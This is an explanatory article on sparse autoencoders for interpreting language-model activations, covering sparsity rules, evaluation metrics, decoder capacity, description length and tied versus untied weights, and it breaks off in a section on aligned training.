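# Decoder capacity and architecture choices in sparse autoencoders

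## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few learned components, chosen from thousands or millions. Its encoder computes how strongly each component is present, and its decoder adds the components together. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, to find out what those models represent. Ideally, each component corresponds to one concept a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation.

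### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of d numbers for every token, called the activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, d is 512 in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call each position a neuron.

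Interpreting an activation by what each neuron responds to works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.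 When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Concepts whose directions overlap can interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, then projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once.

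Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each concept activates both neurons even though the directions do not overlap. Removing superposition also does not guarantee interpretable neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which neurons typically fired alone and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This is one reason to decompose activations after training instead of trying to build a network that needs no decomposition.

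### The encoder, the decoder and the dictionary

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 established SAEs as a tool for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied mainly the residual streams of two Pythia models, using tied weights (one matrix serves as both encoder and decoder). Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 components on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They used separate encoder and decoder matrices, as the standard SAE does.

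Let x be an activation of length d, and let m be the dictionary width. The encoder produces a code z of m numbers, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows and d columns, and the decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and m columns. The biases b_enc and b_dec have lengths m and d, and σ is the rule that makes the code sparse. Each of the m entries of the code is called a latent. Usually m is at least several times d. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons.

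The decoder equation is easier to read one column at a time. If w_i is the i-th column of W_dec, then

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,w_i$$

and every latent that is zero drops out of the sum. Take d = 3 and m = 6, with only latents 2 and 5 active. Let z₂ = 2 and z₅ = 1, with decoder vectors w₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let b_dec = (0.5, 0, 0). Latent 2 contributes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and latent 5 contributes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the bias gives x̂ = (1.7, 2.2, 0.8). If the true activation was (1.8, 2.1, 0.7), the reconstruction misses by 0.1 in each position.

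This is why researchers call the decoder a dictionary. Each column is an entry, a fixed direction that the latent adds to the activation whenever it fires and through which it affects later layers. To find what an entry means, researchers look at the text on which its latent fires. One latent in the Anthropic study responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. Forcing the latent to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. The interpretation of any latent remains a hypothesis, since good reconstruction alone does not show that a column matches a direction the network uses.

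Finding the sparsest code that exactly reproduces an activation from a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. An SAE's encoder instead learns to estimate the code in a single pass, an approach known as amortised inference.

### Rules for keeping the code sparse

With more latents than dimensions, an SAE free to use all of them could reproduce activations without isolating any concept. The original remedy combines a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a penalty on the sum of the code's absolute values, known as the L1 norm:

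$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty also explains why decoder vectors usually have unit length. In the example above, the L1 norm is 2 + 1 = 3. Doubling w₂ and halving z₂ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the norm to 2, and repeating this lowers it further without making the code any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues normalised their dictionary vectors to prevent this. Unit length is useful even without the penalty, because the value of a latent is then the length of its contribution, which makes values comparable across latents.

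The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that it makes latent values too small. Suppose that one latent with a unit decoder vector could reproduce an activation perfectly at the value a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the trained value is too low even when the direction is right. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The loss then has no L1 penalty, only reconstruction error and an auxiliary term that revives unused latents, and the experimenter sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. At equal sparsity, their TopK SAEs reconstructed GPT-2 activations better than ReLU SAEs did.

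Suppose the six latents in the example have values 0.3, 2.0, −0.4, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 before any rule applies. ReLU leaves five of them active, while TopK with k = 2 leaves only 2.0 and 1.0.

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however complicated its activation is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a more flexible rule, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations. If the example shares a batch of two with an activation whose largest values are 0.9 and 0.05, the four values kept are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, so the example gets three latents and the other activation gets one, which still averages two per activation.

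A token's code would then depend on which other tokens shared its batch, which is awkward after training. The remedy is a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each training batch. Recent work such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure. Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every k tested, but k = 16 was the only setting where it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did.

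### Measuring reconstruction

The simplest measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between activation and reconstruction. In the worked example the squared differences add up to 0.03, or 0.01 per position; papers differ over which of the two they report. The raw number also depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio:

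$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

If an SAE's average squared error is 0.03 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean x̄ is 0.30, the SAE explains 90% of the variance.

Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the network uses that direction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

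The cross-entropy score, also called loss recovered, tests the effect on the model itself. Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The experimenter runs the model normally, runs it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and runs it a third time with the activation set to zero. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, the three losses are H_orig, H* and H₀, and the score is

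$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

If the losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0, the score is 90%.

The 4,096-latent SAE of Bricken and colleagues scored 79%. High scores can be misleading, however, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Some papers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, so their scores are not comparable with the rest.

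These numbers are hard to interpret without L0, the average number of non-zero coordinates per activation. In a standard SAE each latent holds one coordinate, so L0 is also the average number of active latents. Allowing more non-zero coordinates nearly always improves reconstruction, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed or plots error against it. Even then, an SAE can achieve low error without explaining anything. An infinitely wide SAE, for example, could reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own latent.

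### Measuring the latents

A dead latent is one that never fires, or has not fired for a long time, which Gao and colleagues define as 10 million tokens. It takes up memory and contributes nothing. In the Anthropic SAE, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in large SAEs without countermeasures. In their largest SAE, only 7% died because they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

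Feature splitting occurs when one concept is spread over several latents. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 they found many more. Some of these splits reflect real distinctions that the smaller dictionary had merged, so splitting is not simply an error, but it makes it hard to say how many latents a concept should have.

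Feature absorption is more clearly a fault. Suppose one latent stands for "mammal" and another for "pig". Representing a pig then takes both latents. If the decoder vector for "pig" also includes the mammal direction, the "pig" latent is enough on its own and the code is sparser, so training tends to produce a "mammal" latent that doesn't fire on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S. It fires on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%, where more specific latents have absorbed the concept, so anyone who trusted the label would be wrong about those words.

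The automated interpretability score is meant to measure readability at scale. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new passages. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. SAEBench instead uses the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions.

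Readers will probably find this measure the most persuasive, and it needs the most care. Overly broad descriptions can score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still earned a high score. Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the trained model, because many fired on a single token and were trivial to describe. Shi and colleagues report a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with partly frozen or constrained random weights scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

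Benchmark scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE repeatedly and concluded that a difference between two single-run interpretability scores should be disregarded if it is smaller than 0.016. In the same audit, mean squared error distinguished SAEs more clearly than any measure of latent quality, although it is the least informative measure of how well an SAE captures concepts.

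### How much decoder per latent

The standard SAE gives each latent one coefficient and one decoder vector of d numbers. This suits concepts that are single directions, but some concepts may not be. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace, whereas one vector with one coefficient can only represent points along a line.

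A designer with a fixed parameter budget could therefore use many latents with one decoder vector each, or fewer latents that each control a small subspace or a whole matrix. Reusing the encoder's weights in the decoder, or sharing a decoder between layers, would free parameters for other uses. The design question is how many decoder parameters each latent should get for a given budget.

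## Counting decoder capacity and comparing it fairly

Researchers can measure decoder capacity in at least four ways, and two designs that match on one measure often differ on another. The first is the number of latents, the units that the sparsity rule switches on or off. The second is the number of decoder vectors per latent, which is one in a standard SAE. A block, which is a latent with b coordinates, has b decoder vectors that span a small subspace. The third is the total number of parameters, which determines how much there is to train and store. The fourth is L0, the number of coordinates active per input, which is how many numbers describe each activation.

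If the dictionary holds m decoder vectors in blocks of size b, and k latents are active at a time, then

$$\text{latents} = \frac{m}{b}, \qquad \text{decoder parameters} = m\,d, \qquad L_0 = k\,b$$

At a fixed dictionary width m, larger blocks therefore mean fewer latents.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) compares two such arrangements on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have d = 768. Both have 24,576 decoder vectors and so 24,576 × 768 = 18,874,368 decoder parameters. In one, every vector has its own latent, and 120 latents are active per token. In the other, the vectors form 4,096 blocks of six, and 20 blocks are active per token.

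| | Single-vector latents | Blocks of six |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 24,576 | 4,096 |
| Decoder vectors per latent | 1 | 6 |
| Decoder parameters | 18.9 million | 18.9 million |
| Active coordinates per token | 120 | 120 |
| Active latents per token | 120 | 20 |
| Bits to name the active latents | 1,089 | 179 |

Matching the number of latents instead would mean using 24,576 blocks of six, which would give the decoder 147,456 vectors and 113 million parameters. With 120 blocks active, each code would have 720 non-zero coordinates for an activation of 768 numbers. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the activation dimension d.

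Some studies do compare models with the same number of latents. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained block-based models on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and increased the block size while holding the number of blocks and of active blocks fixed. They left out configurations with more than about 160,000 decoder vectors or 400 active coordinates. Within those limits, going from blocks of one to blocks of four quadruples both the number of decoder vectors and the number of active coordinates. This is a reasonable way to find out how much a larger latent helps. But finding the best way to arrange a given number of decoder vectors requires holding that number fixed, as Dalili and Mahdavi did.

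The evaluation has to be matched too. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's tests measures whether a latent that detects weekdays also encodes which weekday it is. A block of six gives the classifier six numbers while a single latent gives it one, so they allowed the standard SAEs up to six latents per concept.

### Bits needed to name the active latents

The last row of the table follows from counting sets. There are

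$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

ways to choose k active latents out of n, and naming one of them takes log₂ of that number in bits, if all are equally likely. Six latents with two active allow 15 sets, which takes 3.9 bits. If the same six vectors form three blocks of two, with one block active, there are only three possibilities, or 1.6 bits.

For the GPT-2 example with single-vector latents,

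$$\log_2\binom{24576}{120} = \log_2(24576 \cdot 24575 \cdots 24457) - \log_2(120!) \approx 1749.8 - 660.5 \approx 1089$$

The first term is the cost of listing 120 latents one after another. The second removes the cost of their order, which carries no information. For the blocks,

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{20} = \log_2(4096 \cdot 4095 \cdots 4077) - \log_2(20!) \approx 239.9 - 61.1 \approx 179$$

Each active latent takes about nine bits to label in either arrangement. Blocks need fewer bits in total because each label covers six vectors, so there are 20 labels to send instead of 120.

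The difference of 910 bits also means that for every set of 120 vectors the blocks allow, they rule out about 2⁹¹⁰ others. Whether this restriction is worthwhile depends on whether the vectors in a block belong together.

The 910-bit figure probably overstates the saving, too. It is calculated as if every set of latents were equally likely, whereas a better code would use shorter labels for common combinations. If six single-vector latents nearly always fire together, naming all six takes only slightly more bits than naming one.

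### Why reconstruction error cannot rank designs

Across 288 configurations, Fel and colleagues found that explained variance rose with the number of latents, the number of active latents and the block size. This is expected because setting the extra coefficients to zero turns a larger design into a smaller one, so the larger design's best fit cannot be worse.

For the same reason, the choice of what to hold fixed can decide the comparison in advance. If the numbers of latents and active latents are fixed, larger blocks have the advantage. If the numbers of decoder vectors and active coordinates are fixed, single-vector latents have the advantage because, if coefficients can be negative, any sum of 20 six-vector blocks is also a sum of 120 separately chosen vectors. Training doesn't always reach the optimum, so actual results can differ, but a lower error is weak evidence that a design suits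 the network's concepts better.

Dictionary width causes a similar problem. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is "not a fair comparison", because a wider dictionary can carry more information at the same L0. In the example, doubling the width to 49,152 while keeping 120 latents active adds about 120 bits to the information needed to identify the active latents, one bit for each.

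The limit of this is an infinitely wide SAE with a latent for every activation, which Gao and colleagues call structureless. It would have the best tradeoff between error and sparsity, but it is only a lookup table, and none of its latents shows what two activations have in common.

Ordinary dictionaries can also reconstruct well without finding the right components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four SAE architectures on synthetic activations built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

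### When the wrong L0 favours the wrong dictionary

Holding L0 fixed does not solve the problem if the chosen value is wrong. Suppose two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Both are present 80% of the time, and the first is present alone the other 20%, so the true L0 is 1.8. An SAE with one latent per concept but only one active at a time misses a whole concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.8. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, the error falls to zero, but no latent represents the second concept.

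Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this effect in a larger toy model with 50 correlated features on perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 11 of which are present at a time. Because they knew the true features, they could build the correct SAE by hand and compare it with trained ones. With L0 set to 5, the correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE reached 2.73 with latents that mixed features. At an L0 of 11, training recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, training again produced incorrect latents, although many were still correct.

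They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. The usual plot of error against L0 would lead a researcher to discard the correct SAE.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing. Latents that absorb pieces of the same features have more similar decoder vectors, so mixing raises the average similarity. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity jumped once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents at about the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 under 100. The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one, since on one Gemma layer the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range.

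When block sizes differ, equal L0 does not mean equal room for concepts. In the GPT-2 example, 120 active coordinates can represent 120 separate concepts as single-vector latents but only 20 as blocks. If a typical activation contained 60 concepts, there would be too few blocks but more than enough single-vector latents. A comparison at one setting could then mostly reflect that mismatch. Dalili and Mahdavi guarded against this by repeating their GPT-2 comparison at several widths and several values of L0.

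### Description length

Description length puts the separate costs into one unit, bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, which latents are active and their values. Over a large dataset, the decoder's share of the cost becomes negligible. With D latents and B bits per value, the code for one activation takes at most about

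$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, since its reconstruction captured only 93% of the variance.

The paper also considers a lookup table with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. It reports that this table needs 13,993 bits, but that figure comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

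A sparser code can have a longer description length. If two independent concepts, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, one latent for each gives an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third latent for "A and B together", and letting the others fire only when their concept appears alone, lowers L0 to 0.19. But if each latent's on-off state is coded separately, the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. The extra latent would shorten the description if the concepts nearly always appeared together. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using description length to test whether a split is worthwhile.

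Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error trained on images of handwritten digits, the ones whose latents resembled pen strokes had the shortest description. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, while narrower and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the need for nearly equal error makes the method hard to use in practice. Fel and colleagues get around this by also counting the bits needed to correct the reconstruction. Their total for G latents, of which k are active, is

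$$L_\delta(x) = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{active set}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(z)}_{\text{code}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(r)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}L(D)}_{\text{dictionary}}$$

where δ is the squared error that the receiver will tolerate, r is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, D is here the decoder itself, and N is the number of tokens that share it.

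The active-set term is the 1,089 or 179 bits already calculated. The code term is the number of bits needed to encode the coordinates' values. A coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, so if the variance is 16 times δ, each coordinate takes 2 bits, and 120 of them take 240 bits in either arrangement.

The residual term applies the same rule to the reconstruction's errors, so a direction with error below δ adds almost no bits. This term lets us compare designs that differ in reconstruction quality. Suppose both arrangements leave errors above δ in all 768 directions. The blocks would lose their 910-bit advantage only if their error variance in every direction were about five times that of the other arrangement.

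The dictionary term is the number of bits needed to describe the decoder, divided by the number of tokens in the data. Fel and colleagues count ½ log₂ N bits for each free parameter. With the 300 million tokens on which Dalili and Mahdavi trained, the example's decoder adds about 0.9 bits per token in either arrangement. With one million tokens, it would add nearly 190 bits per token.

This term also rules out the lookup table. With 300 million entries, identifying the right one takes only 28 bits, far fewer than either SAE needs. But each entry is used for only one token, so the dictionary adds about 10,800 bits per token.

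These totals depend on several assumptions. The active-set term treats all combinations as equally likely, and the code and residual terms use formulas for normally distributed values. The experimenter also chooses δ. Fel and colleagues based their choice on how far they could degrade DINOv3's activations before simple classifiers trained on them got worse. Image classification and segmentation stayed accurate until only about 80% of the variance remained, but depth estimation needed about 90%, so the right δ depends on the task.

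The comparison also depends on which counts it holds fixed. Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions at moderate block sizes, but they fixed the numbers of total and active blocks, which makes the active-set term the same for every block size. Their descriptions were therefore shorter because smaller residuals outweighed longer codes, not because of any saving in labels.

Even a perfect measure of description length would not guarantee one concept per latent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and error, which is true of any added requirement. The paper's more informative result is that, in a toy model, when the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts, a pure SAE with no more error needs more active latents. How many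 more depends on how often concepts occur together. Training for short, accurate codes can therefore favour mixed latents, whatever the block size.

### Do interpretability scores predict usefulness?

Scores computed directly on the latents are often too noisy to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four close variants of one architecture with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants more reliably than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Comparing block sizes therefore requires several training runs per design to tell whether a small gap is real.

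In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated interpretability scores predict success at steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activation to change what the model writes. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). For each SAE, they scored 1,000 latents for interpretability and tested steering on 100 concepts. A language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, for a combined score from 0 to 2.

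Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if two rankings always agree and −1 if they always disagree, was 0.298 between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest at an L0 of about 50, where τ_b was 0.54. At an L0 of about 520, τ_b was −0.22, which could easily be chance.

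Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The correlation between interpretability and the improvement from selection was −0.069, with an interval that included zero. They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the best steering latents. This conclusion is too strong, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's starting score, so an SAE can show a large improvement simply because it started badly. The result shows that interpretability does not predict which SAEs gain most from selection, but an interpretable SAE might still steer better afterwards.

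All five architectures in the study had one decoder vector per latent, so the results may not carry over to blocks. Steering with a block requires choosing a direction within its subspace, whereas a standard latent has only one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi also suggest that a block holding several related values may be harder to capture in one description. If so, a lower interpretability score could partly reflect how much the block contains.

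## Tied, aligned and absent decoders

A tied decoder adds no weights, because each latent uses the same vector to detect its concept and to write it into the reconstruction. A dictionary of width m therefore needs md weights instead of 2md. For the GPT-2 example with 24,576 latents, tying reduces the number of weights from 37.7 million to 18.9 million.

### Why early SAEs tied their weights

Tying is older than interpretability research on language models. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* explains that designers of early autoencoders tied the weights to restrict capacity. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), a forerunner of TopK SAEs, also used tied weights. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights when they applied SAEs to language models because they expected the direction that detects a concept to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it. Tying also halved memory use and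 removed any ambiguity about whether to interpret a latent's encoder or decoder vector.

Simple geometry supports tied weights when a latent fires alone. If w is a unit-length decoder vector, the multiple of w closest to an activation x is (w·x)w. The best coefficient is therefore the projection of x onto w, which is what a tied encoder without biases computes. When other latents also fire and their decoder vectors are not orthogonal to w, the projection is generally no longer the best coefficient.

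### When detecting and writing need different directions

Suppose two concepts have the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). A tied encoder gives 1 for the first latent but also 0.6 for the second, whose concept is absent. The reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.36. An encoder bias of −0.6 sets the second latent to 0 but also reduces the first to 0.4, so the squared error is still 0.36.

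A separate encoder can avoid both errors. With the same decoder vectors, the first latent could have the encoder vector v₁ = (1, −0.75) and the second v₂ = (0, 1.25). Each encoder vector is then perpendicular to the other concept's direction, so neither concept activates the wrong latent.

| Concepts present | Activation | Tied | Tied, bias −0.6 | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0 | 1, 0 |
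| Second | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6, 1.6 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A tied SAE could also reach zero error by moving its second vector to (0, 1), perpendicular to the first. But then that vector would no longer point along the second concept, and both latents would fire whenever the second concept appeared alone. Matching pursuit needs only one dictionary because it subtracts each vector's contribution before choosing the next.

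Perfect cancellation is possible here because there are only two concepts in two dimensions. In a real SAE, the other decoder vectors usually span the whole space, so no encoder vector can be perpendicular to all of them. The encoder can cancel the most harmful overlaps, but the bias or the sparsity rule must handle the rest.

Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of adjustment in their SAEs and left the weights untied for this reason. Their three base64 latents had similar decoder vectors, but the encoder vectors were further apart, which helped distinguish the three kinds of string. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. In a comment published with the paper, he argued that the encoder has to separate a concept from similar ones, while the decoder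 only has to approximate the concept's direction.

Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the encoder and decoder on the residual stream, but they saw some on activations from MLP layers, the parts of the model that contain its neurons. Many latents died in the MLP dictionaries. When a dictionary had twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to interpret. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive.

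### How far trained encoders and decoders agree

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in two published collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mean is about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it is much lower at every depth. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, as in the example above, and 0.55 is 57 degrees. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the two vectors are clearly related but far from interchangeable.

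Encoder and decoder vectors can reveal different things about a latent. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with the model's vectors for input tokens, and decoder vectors with its vectors for output tokens. In early layers of Llama, many encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens, such as variants of one word, while almost no decoder vectors favoured a coherent group of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder vectors favoured such a group, and the encoder matches had almost disappeared. A researcher who looked only at decoder vectors would miss most of what latents in early layers respond to.

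Gemma showed no such split, but it uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and Llama does not. The two collections also come from different training efforts. The gap between 0.8 and the lower Llama values therefore can't be attributed to the SAE architecture alone.

### The same freedom allows absorption

Encoder and decoder vectors can also differ for a bad reason. Return to the "mammal" and "pig" latents, and let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit directions, so that a mammal other than a pig gives the activation f₁ and a pig gives f₁ + f₂. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and set the vectors as follows:

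| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Value for another mammal | Value for a pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Pig | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of a pig is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is exact for every δ. But as δ rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the latent values falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if the decoder vectors have unit length. At δ = 1 the mammal latent no longer fires on pigs. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses a proof of this kind to show that reconstruction stays perfect at every degree of absorption while the sparsity penalty shrinks, so training favours full absorption.

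Tying blocks this solution, because the mammal latent cannot subtract f₂ in the encoder without also subtracting it in the decoder. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested the idea on four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions, where one concept occurred only together with another. The untied SAE absorbed the more general concept, while the tied SAE recovered all four correctly. With ten concepts in nine dimensions, the tied SAE still found the right directions, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero.

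The freedom that lets an encoder separate overlapping concepts also lets it absorb one concept into another, and a low cosine similarity does not show which has happened.

Tying also doesn't guarantee that each latent represents a single concept. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe how an SAE with too few latents can mix concepts. They considered a tied SAE with one latent and two concepts, where the general concept appears alone 30% of the time and together with the specific one 10% of the time. A latent that points exactly at the general concept has an expected squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.07, so training mixes the two. Tying doesn't prevent this because the mixing affects both the encoder and the decoder.

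Chanin and colleagues also found signs of this in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors shifted along the new ones. The shift was largest in narrow SAEs, but it exceeded the level expected from noise even with 65,536 latents. An SAE for a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has concepts, so tying may not work as well there as it does in toy models, where every concept can have its own latent.

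### Aligned training

Some designs fall between tied and fully separate weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) starts the decoder as the transpose of the encoder, then lets the two diverge, with a penalty on large weights. If the decoder vectors must have unit length, a penalty on squared weights acts only on the encoder. Among all encoder vectors whose inner product with a unit decoder vector w is 1, the shortest is w itself, so the penalty should keep the encoder vector close to w.

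Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, turn that inner product into a hard constraint. For a latent with encoder vector v and decoder vector w, they define the alignment score

$$a_i = v_i \cdot w_i$$

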